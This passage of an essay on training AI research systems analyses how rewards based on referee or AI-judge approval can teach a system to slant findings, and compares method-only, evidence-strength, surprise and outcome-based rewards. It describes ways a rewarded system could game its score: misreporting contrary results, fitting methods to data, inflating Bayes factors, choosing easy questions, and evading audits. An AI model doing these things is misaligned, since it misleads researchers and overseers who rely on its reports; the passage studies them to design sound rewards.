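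A judge like this may be rewarding agreement. Tong and colleagues found that its advantage persisted when papers matched in author and institution, or in topic. That rules out some simple explanations, but it doesn't show whether the judge favors well-made studies or welcome conclusions. Abstracts usually state the findings, so the judge could learn which findings researchers in a field like. It could also learn to favor shocking claims, since these may get more citations than sound but expected ones. Bem's experiments on precognition, for example, drew replies, replications and a meta-analysis, whose writers all had reason to cite them. Tong and colleagues tested neither possibility, but someone could do so by swapping the findings in otherwise identical abstracts, as Mahoney did with his curves, and seeing whether the judge's choices changed.

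Findings in the abstracts may explain some of the judge's earlier success at predicting referees' scores. In a later comparison, Xin and colleagues gave the judge descriptions of ideas that left out the findings. It picked the more cited idea 60.6% of the time, better than the 22 other existing systems they tested, but it agreed with conference referees on only 51.6% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. On pairs where one idea came from a person and the other from an AI model, it agreed with the experts' choice only 20% of the time. The role of the findings is still an inference, because the two tests also used different papers and a different format, and one may have had more closely matched pairs.

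### Journals' decisions and scientists' ratings

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journals' decisions instead of citations. They sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers and trained models to predict, from a short research pitch, which tier had published the work. The pitch gave only the question and the theory behind it, without the methods, results, authors or journal. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The accuracy of the best model for each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best model was right 59.2% of the time, while the majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties.

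The model can't lower a pitch's score because of results that the pitch leaves out, but the verdicts used to train it may reflect those results, as with Xin and colleagues' model of research ideas. A pitch also shows which theory the researchers started from, so agreement with a popular theory could raise its score directly. Gong and colleagues warn that such models may inherit a bias towards dominant paradigms, but they didn't measure it. They did find that a model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 rated recent management papers correctly 46.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer papers. They attribute the gap to rising standards, because the model trained on older papers put too many papers in the top tier. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that the field's beliefs had changed.

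The third study came closest to separating belief from quality, because scientists rated each hypothesis's probability of being true separately from its novelty and feasibility. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose hypotheses about puzzles from recent preprints and asked the preprints' authors to rate them. They received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated higher. In biology, it was right 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability of being true. As a rough benchmark, independent conference referees agreed about which of two papers was better 61% of the time.

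Models trained only on novelty did no better than chance at predicting feasibility, so the marks for novelty and feasibility measure different things. A developer can choose which marks to train on, but a single number such as a citation count doesn't allow that choice.

Even so, the marks depended on how closely a hypothesis resembled the scientist's own. For each 0.1 increase in similarity, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the mark for probability was about 0.34 points higher on a nine-point scale and the mark for novelty about 0.32 points lower. That could be bias, but the scientists had studied these puzzles and may have had good evidence for their own answers. Nobody checked which hypotheses were true, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the scientists were biased. Their willingness to pursue an idea depended more than twice as much on a point of probability as on a point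 of novelty or feasibility. A reward based on willingness would therefore tend to favour what scientists already believed.

AI models already seldom propose that an expected effect is absent. For 90.6% of the papers whose human authors had proposed this, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues found that models not trained on human approval did not consistently propose more of these hypotheses, so such training may not be the cause. They also found that AI judges' ratings correlated at most 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, which is a reason for caution about AI models' votes for the ideas that Tong and colleagues' system produced.

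### Readers adjust, but a fixed reward does not

The newspapers' readers limit the slant by recognising it and adjusting for it. If they kept raising their opinion to 52% after every report of failure and lowering it to 43% after every report of success, an ordinary newspaper whose reports were never checked would always report failure, instead of misreporting 23% of its contrary evidence. A reward model that developers train once and then leave alone doesn't adjust. If it gives higher scores for agreement, nothing in the reward would limit the system it trains to a moderate slant. None of the three studies tested this. *TIGER* (2026), which is about training a generator on a particular researcher's preferences, warns of a related failure, in which an imperfect reward favours polished descriptions, repackaged literature or unsupported claims of completed experiments.

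Developers can retrain the reward model on newer verdicts, but these may come from a community with the same beliefs. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes an AI referee that learns from a paper's later citations instead of from the consensus of its referees. That allows more time to find out whether the paper is right, although citations still reflect the community's opinion.

A shared reward model could also remove the disagreement among referees that sometimes lets a contrary study get published. Gong and colleagues' management models agreed with one another much more than the human panels did, with agreement coefficients of 0.50 to 0.60 compared with 0.03 to 0.05. In the example of the journal that rejects unreliable studies, an occasional referee with a higher prior could accept a contrary study, but a single model with the majority's 5% prior would reject all of them.

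## Choosing what a reward for research should score

An AI system rewarded for a referee's approval can learn to slant its reports towards the referee's beliefs. To avoid this, a developer has to score something else. The main candidates are the method alone, the strength of the evidence, how far the study changes people's beliefs, and how well the system's conclusions match what later turns out to be true.

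The choice of what to score matters a lot in the worked example. There, the hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true, 80% of studies are reliable, and the unreliable ones support the hypothesis half the time.

| What the reward scores | Contrary result | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall approval | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Method, judged without the results | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Strength of evidence | 9 to 1 for the hypothesis | 9 to 1 against it |
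| Change of belief | 5% to 32% | 5% to 0.6% |
| Later outcome, on average | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Expert approval is quick and easy to get, and it draws on everything the expert knows, including a sense of when a result is too odd to trust. The marks of 0.29 and 0.88 are correct as long as authors report what they found, but using approval as the reward discourages them from doing so.

### Judging the method without the results

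Mahoney's remedy was to ask referees to evaluate a study's relevance and method without seeing its results. In the worked example, such a referee gives the study 0.8 whatever it found, so a system gains nothing by changing the result. But Mahoney's referees had disagreed so much that he wondered how an editor could use their marks, and he warned that training them to agree might only give them all the same prejudice.

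Journals have tried two versions. In one, authors remove the results from a finished paper. In the other, called a Registered Report, authors submit a plan before doing the research, and the journal promises to publish the findings, whatever they are, if the authors follow the plan. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) trace this format to a 2012 proposal and explain that it splits peer review into two stages so that referees judge the research before anyone knows the outcome.

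Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, describe a pilot for a special issue of *Comparative Political Studies* that accepted both versions. The editors sent ten of the 19 submissions to referees and accepted three. Of the referees they approached, 37% declined, compared with the journal's usual 47%. The editors thought the reviews were better than average and that referees paid much more attention to theory and design. But nobody reviewed the same papers in the ordinary way, so the pilot can't show that hiding the results caused these differences.

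Referees and authors had most trouble with the possibility that a study would find no effect. Findley and colleagues give the example of a referee who never believed that sunspots influence social movements and sees no reason to publish a study showing that they don't. Hiding the results doesn't solve this problem, since the referee can guess the likely result from the question and reject the study because the question seems silly. A low prior therefore still affects the decision, but through the referee's judgment of whether the question deserves an answer, which is arguably where it belongs.

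The other evidence is favourable but limited. In a trial from 2016 to 2020, BMC Psychology let authors opt for results-free review, then went back to its ordinary system. Button, Clark and colleagues' *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review* describes a study at the same journal that was meant to prepare for a full trial and had no comparison group. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* summarises a comparison of Registered Reports with ordinary papers. Brian Nosek, one of its authors, told Times Higher Education that the Registered Reports scored higher on average on every criterion. But Nosek directs the Center, which promotes the format, and researchers who choose it may be more careful to begin with. A randomised trial would deal with the second problem, and the Center's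 *The Registered Revisions Project* describes one for papers whose referees have asked for new data or analyses. A lottery decides whether the authors follow the usual process or submit a plan that the journal can accept before they do the extra work.

The main objection to results-blind review is that results can reveal hidden flaws. In the worked example, 100 of the 140 contrary studies are unreliable, and a referee who sees only the method still gives each of them 0.8. As a minor example, the table of results gave referees a second chance to notice Mahoney's typing mistake.

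Findley and colleagues discuss a more serious case, a 2014 study by LaCour and Green of whether canvassing increases support for gay marriage. It reported a huge, lasting effect, unlike nearly all earlier research on persuasion, and the journal later retracted it over allegations that the data were fabricated. Findley and colleagues speculate that referees who hadn't seen the results might have looked harder at how the data were collected. They may be right, but results-free review would also have hidden the size of the effect, which was the most suspicious thing about the study.

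This is a good reason not to rely on the method mark when deciding what to believe, but a weaker reason not to use it as a reward, because 0.8 is right on average over all 1,000 studies. A referee can also still investigate odd results afterwards.

A system can game a method mark by describing a careful experiment but running it carelessly. It can also list so many hypotheses in its plan that at least one is bound to be supported, which Findley and colleagues call "hypothesis trolling". If it already has the results, it can write a method to suit them. Human authors may do this routinely, since one of Mahoney's referees didn't see how anyone could write an introduction and a method before having the results. Developers can prevent this more easily than journals can, because they can withhold the data until the system has submitted its plan, then compare the plan with a log of every command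 the system ran.

### Whether AI judges notice bad methods

Rewarding research for its method also requires a judge that can recognise a bad method. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this with plans for machine-learning experiments. They used language models to reconstruct the plans from papers that major conferences had singled out for presentation, and to make a second version of each plan with one serious flaw. For example, the altered plan might change something else along with the method under test, so nobody could tell which caused the result. The typical plan was about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of it.

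AI models had to pick the sounder of the two versions. They judged each of the 1,858 pairs twice, in opposite orders, and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs. The older Opus 4.6 picked the sounder plan about 66% of the time but was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so its answer often depended on which plan it read first.

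Some of the mistakes were probably due to errors in the benchmark. After people with graduate training in the field reviewed a sample of the pairs, Ebadian and colleagues estimated that 86% contained a real and consequential flaw. In many of the rest, the reviewer thought the altered plan was a reasonable alternative. The researchers had also removed pairs that were easy for a group of models, so the scores would have been higher on an unfiltered set.

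A reward usually has to score one plan at a time, and this was harder. When models rated each plan separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 rated the sound version higher in 68.8% of pairs, counting ties as half. No other model did better, and guessing would give 50%. A system trained on such ratings would often get a higher score for a flawed plan than for a sound one.

In their explanations, the models often identified the flaw and then excused it. One model chose a plan that leaked information to the method under test, because the plan disclosed the leak and the sound version was less specific. Another chose a flawed plan because it followed common practice. These explanations suggest that a system trained by these judges could raise its score by adding detail and following convention. Rewarding convention could also bring a field's beliefs back into the method mark, since a field's usual methods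 may be partly why it holds a mistaken belief.

On the 896 hardest pairs, the two models tested did much better when told that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind of flaw to look for. The agreement effect among Koehler's scientists was also smaller on specific questions than on general ones. A developer should therefore ask specific questions, such as whether the method had access to the test data or whether both methods received the same amount of tuning, instead of asking for a single soundness score.

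### Scoring the strength of the evidence

A referee who does look at the results can report how strongly they favour one hypothesis over the other, without including the referee's own prior. In the worked example, a study supports the hypothesis 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A contrary result therefore has a Bayes factor of 9 for the hypothesis, and an expected result has a factor of 9 against it. Readers can apply the factor to their own priors without knowing what the referee believed. To avoid double counting, the referee has to calculate it from the study's original reliability of 80%, not from the 29%.

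If the reward is the size of the factor, both results earn the same reward, but only because unreliable studies in this example are as likely to support the hypothesis as to contradict it. If unreliable studies supported it only 5% of the time, a result contrary to the referee's belief would have a factor of 81, and an expected result would have a factor of about 5. This difference would be legitimate because it would come from what unreliable studies tend to find, not from the referee's opinion of the hypothesis. However, a system that knew about the difference could earn more by reporting the contrary result.

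Exaggeration is the greater danger. A Bayes factor depends on assumptions, as the dispute over Bem's experiments showed, and a system that can choose them after seeing the data will choose ones that make the factor larger. It can also run ten analyses and report the one with the largest factor. Somebody else should therefore choose the assumptions and the analysis before the data come in.

### The case for rewarding surprise

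If research is rewarded for changing beliefs, the contrary result earns about six times as much as the expected one, because it moves belief by 27 percentage points instead of 4. It earns more even though the hypothesis it supports is still false 68% of the time.

The economists Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, make the best case for this kind of reward. They assume that readers have limited attention and use published findings to choose a policy. If the journal publishes nothing, readers keep the policy they would have chosen anyway. A study that leaves the policy unchanged takes up their attention without benefit, so the journal should prefer findings that change beliefs a lot.

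The value of a surprising result depends on the decision it informs. If readers are choosing something like a tax rate, and the harm grows with the square of their error, the value of publishing a finding is the square of the change in their best estimate. By that measure, the contrary result in the worked example is worth nearly 40 times as much as the expected one. If the decision is yes or no, only findings that change the answer have any value. Readers who will adopt a treatment once it is more likely than not to work would still reject it after the first contrary study, which puts that probability at 32%, so that study on its own would be worthless to them. The second study would have value because it takes the probability to 81%, which is enough for them to adopt the treatment.

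Unsurprising results become more valuable if more evidence is coming. Suppose a faulty study later supports the hypothesis. Readers who already know about one unsurprising result will raise the probability they give the hypothesis from 0.6% to 5%, whereas readers who don't will raise it from 5% to 32%. Frankel and Kasy find that publishing a null result is most useful if the result is precise and the later evidence will be good enough to change people's minds but not to settle the question.

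Frankel and Kasy also acknowledge that if a journal chooses papers for their findings, the published estimates are biased and the usual confidence intervals are wrong. The American Economic Association quotes Frankel as telling reformers that "we have to be careful here", because if a gatekeeper must choose what people pay attention to, highlighting the studies that change beliefs more has a benefit. But Frankel and Kasy's online appendix (2020) shows that a journal that aims to publish estimates close to the truth should instead prefer *unsurprising* results, which are also the most likely to replicate. Kasy (2021) concludes that people need to say which goal they have in mind before they argue about reforms.

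The appendix also allows for hidden flaws in studies, which can make a more extreme result change beliefs less. Suppose a referee's best guess for an effect is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The referee thinks that 80% of studies have a standard error of 1 and the rest have a hidden problem that raises it to 10. An estimate of 3 should move the referee's best guess to about 1.1, but an estimate of 6 should move it only to 0.07, because a result that extreme almost certainly came from a flawed study. If a journal's goal is to change beliefs, it should therefore publish the estimate of 3 and reject the estimate of 6.

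### An AI system that looks for surprises

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses surprise as its reward. Given a dataset, the system proposes hypotheses, then writes and runs the code to test them. It prompts a language model, GPT-4o, several times to judge whether a hypothesis is true, then does so again with the test result included. The share of "true" answers estimates what the model believes.

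Suppose the program asks ten times before the result and ten times after, and gets 2 "true" answers in the first round and 9 in the second. It adds one imaginary answer of each kind to avoid extremes, which makes the prior 3/12, or 25%. For the posterior it pools both rounds, which gives 12/22, or 55%. Because belief has crossed 50%, the system records a surprise and gets a reward. A change that stays on one side of 50% gets no reward, so the contrary study in the worked example, which ends at 32%, would get none. The system then spends more time on lines of inquiry that have produced surprises, while still trying some neglected ones.

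Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with a budget of 500 hypotheses each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods did. In a study of more than 500 hypotheses, about two-thirds of the findings that surprised the model also surprised experts in the field.

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) set out to correct a flaw in the system, which asked for the model's prior without mentioning anything the system had already discovered. After finding that large lakes contain more species of fish than small ones, it could still count as surprising the finding that the largest lakes contain the most. In the worked example, a reader who went back to 5% before each contrary study would move to 32% every time, and would find the hundredth study as surprising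 as the first. If the reader kept the updated belief instead, the first three studies would move it by 27, 49 and 16 points, and later ones would hardly move it at all.

Experts in neuroscience and social science confirmed that this was a real problem. The neuroscience experts judged that earlier discoveries had given a substantial hint of the result in 30% of the 44 surprises they reviewed, and the social science experts judged the same of 25% of the 32 they reviewed. The correction was to show the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior, which produced a net reduction in surprises of about 37.5%. Some surprises disappeared (53.5% of the original number), while other findings became surprising for the first time (16%).

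Putting the corrected surprise into the reward barely changed how many real surprises the system found. Changing how the system chose its next hypothesis increased the number of surprises that survived the correction by 31%. The new version skipped a hypothesis if earlier findings had already changed the model's belief about it, and favored hypotheses least like those it had tested.

Neither version rewards the system for being right. If a coding error produces a strange result and the model treats it as true, the system is rewarded as if it had made a discovery. Using experts' surprise doesn't fix this, because a false result should surprise an expert too. A system rewarded for surprise could learn to prefer fragile analyses for the same reason that one rewarded for approval could learn to prefer safe conclusions.

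A developer can keep most of the benefit by setting the reward before anyone knows the result, based on how much surprise the study is expected to produce. The standard unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the worked example, a contrary result provides 0.53 bits and an expected one 0.05, but contrary results are rare, so the average is 0.12. The same study of a hypothesis with an even chance of being true would provide 0.53 bits on average. This reward favours questions whose answers are in doubt, and a system can't increase it by changing the answer. The system can still present a settled question as open, so someone else should set the prior.

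### Waiting for the outcome

The remaining option is to wait until the truth is known and reward the system for having been right, which turns outcome-based updating into a training method. The details of the reward matter because, as the previous section showed, a system that only has to answer yes or no can be right more often by always giving the expected answer than by reporting what its studies find.

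A proper scoring rule avoids this by asking for a probability. If $p$ is the probability that the system gives the hypothesis, and $\theta$ is 1 if the hypothesis turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't, the reward can be

$$1 - (p-\theta)^2$$

which is 1 minus the Brier score. To see why honesty is the best policy, let $q$ be the probability that the evidence really supports. The average reward is then

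$$1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2$$

The system can't change the middle term, and the last term is zero only if the system states $p = q$. After a contrary result in the worked example, a forecast of 32% scores 0.78 on average. A system that ignores the study and stays at 5% scores 0.71, and one that hides the result and forecasts 0.6%, as if the study had gone the other way, scores 0.68.

An honest forecast scores 0.99 after an expected result. The system has no reason to misreport, since a false forecast only lowers its score, although this reward resembles the old preference for agreement. The system does have a reason to choose easy questions, because forecasting 5% without doing any research scores 0.95.

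The remedy is to reward improvement on the 5% forecast. A system that moves to 32% then gains 0.44 if the hypothesis is true and loses 0.10 if it is false. The average gain is 0.07, compared with 0.002 after an expected result. These averages are the squares of the changes in belief, as in Frankel and Kasy's example of the tax rate. The surprising result still earns nearly 40 times as much on average, but the system now loses reward if the result was misleading. Somebody else has to set the 5%, because a system that set its own starting forecast could choose a foolish one and collect the reward for correcting it.

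Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained models with this reward in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains about 96,000 hypotheses on how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells depend on, and which genetic variants are associated with which traits. For each hypothesis, a model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers hold back the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly and use its result as $\theta$. Half the hypotheses are true by this standard, and always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

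Without training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did no better than that forecaster. Given one true and one false hypothesis, they would assign the higher probability to the true one about 74% and 75% of the time, respectively, but their probabilities were too low overall, which cancelled this advantage. Telling them to assume an even chance at the start made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but made them worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones.

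Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of a much smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. All of them had Brier scores below 0.25 in all three fields. The best scored 0.177 and ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time, though its training used a proper scoring rule other than $1-(p-\theta)^2$. The versions trained on $1-(p-\theta)^2$ had the best-calibrated probabilities, so things they gave a 70% probability happened close to 70% of the time.

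A model with a good average score could still respond badly to individual pieces of evidence. Every model tended to overreact. When evidence moved an untrained Qwen3's odds by a factor of 9, the outcomes typically justified a factor of only about 1.3. For the same movement, the justified factor was about 7 for one of the versions trained on $1-(p-\theta)^2$, but only about 2.5 for the version with the best Brier score. So a developer who wants a judge to report Bayes factors has to test them separately from the average score.

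The trained models also helped to choose experiments. When the researchers used a trained model's probabilities to calculate which experiment should provide the most information, the top-ranked experiment provided about 0.155 bits on average. Asking a leading model to pick an experiment gave at most 0.062 bits, and picking at random gave 0.023. The trained model was no better than the others when the researchers asked it to pick, so the gain came from combining reliable probabilities with an explicit calculation.

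Two limitations matter for contrary results. First, when the researchers trained a model on two of the fields and tested it on the third, it kept between 26% and 70% of its improvement. Its probabilities were still on the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Second, half of the benchmark's hypotheses are true by design. A system that learned to expect that proportion would give a probability of 90% after the contrary study in the worked example, where the correct probability is 32%. Developers would have to supply the correct prior, which is another reason to keep the prior separate from the strength of the evidence.

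### Delay, cost and questions without an outcome

Igoe and colleagues could score forecasts immediately because the experiments were already finished. New research has no known result to score against. A replication can take years, and even the large project by Tyner and colleagues covered only 274 claims, whereas EDB-Bio has 32,000 training cases in each field. Old results are easier to get, but a model may have memorized them in training. Ebadian and colleagues found models citing supposed recollections of the original paper, some of which were wrong.

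Developers don't need to check every study. If they check one in ten and multiply its score by ten, the average reward stays the same, although individual rewards become much noisier. They should choose which studies to check at random, without looking at the findings. If they check only surprising reports, a careless system can avoid being caught by reporting what everyone expects.

The outcome may also be wrong. In EDB-Bio, "true" means that one direct experiment met a threshold, and a replication can share the original study's flaws. A system rewarded for predicting such results will learn to predict the flaws as well. This is a problem if the developer wants to know what causes what, and not only what the next experiment will show.

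Some research questions never get an outcome to score against. Nobody can rerun a war to find out what caused it, and no experiment will show whether a concept was a useful way to organise a field. Developers could ask a panel of experts for an answer, but then they would be rewarding approval again. For these questions they have to rely on judgments of the method and the evidence, and accept that the forecast will never be checked.

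### Combining the standards

None of the standards is enough alone, but they suit different parts of a review, and the referee's prior should count in only some of those parts.

| Part of the review | May it use the prior? | What should happen if someone swaps the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Is the question worth asking? | Yes | No change |
| Is the method sound? | No | No change |
| How strong is the evidence? | No | Same strength in the other direction, unless faulty studies favour one side |
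| Is the hypothesis true? | Yes | 32% becomes 0.6% |
| Is there a hidden error? | Yes | A 71% chance becomes 12% |

The order of the steps matters. The system submits its question and plan before it has any data. One judge scores how much the study can be expected to teach, using a prior that the system didn't choose, and another scores the method by answering specific questions. The developer fixes both scores before the system runs the study. The system then reports the Bayes factor and its probability for the hypothesis as separate numbers. The developer checks a random sample of studies by comparing the log with the plan and, where possible, the forecast with an outcome, and rewards improvement on the prior.

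A referee who thinks a result is too strange to be true can say so in answer to the last two questions in the table, and can ask for the data or a replication. That suspicion is useful to readers and editors, but it shouldn't affect the reward. The reward can include a penalty for failing a check, as long as expected results face the same checks.

Overall approval is easy to collect, but including it in the reward can favor dishonest reporting. In the worked example, a system that reports a contrary result as an expected one gains about 0.60 in approval and loses 0.10 in the outcome score, so honest reporting scores higher only if approval makes up less than about 14% of the total. If developers check one study in ten and forget to multiply the outcome score by ten to compensate, the limit falls below 2%.

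A developer can test whether a judge is following the table by repeating Mahoney's experiment on it. The developer takes a finished report and makes a second version whose findings support the opposite conclusion equally clearly, with the abstract, tables and discussion changed to match. The judge then marks each version separately. If it gives the method 0.88 in one version and 0.29 in the other, it is scoring whether it agrees with the findings, whatever its instructions were. If the judge isn't supposed to see the results, any consistent gap must come from hints in the introduction or the plan.

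Mahoney's groups were too small to show how large the effect was. An AI judge can read both versions of the same report without remembering the first, which makes the comparison far more precise. If the difference in score between the two versions typically varies by 20 points from one report to the next, about 125 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 5 points. The developer should keep these pairs out of the training data, or the judge may learn to score them alike while still discounting results that contradict its beliefs in other reports.

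A judge can pass this test and still be biased against a whole topic. For example, it may give low marks to every telepathy experiment, whatever the result. To detect that bias, the developer has to change the study's topic while keeping the method and numbers the same, as Yang did with alcohol and vaccines. Swapping the findings also can't show whether 32% was the right answer, because a judge with an unreasonable prior will change its answer in the right direction and still be wrong about both versions. Only checking its answers against outcomes can reveal that error.
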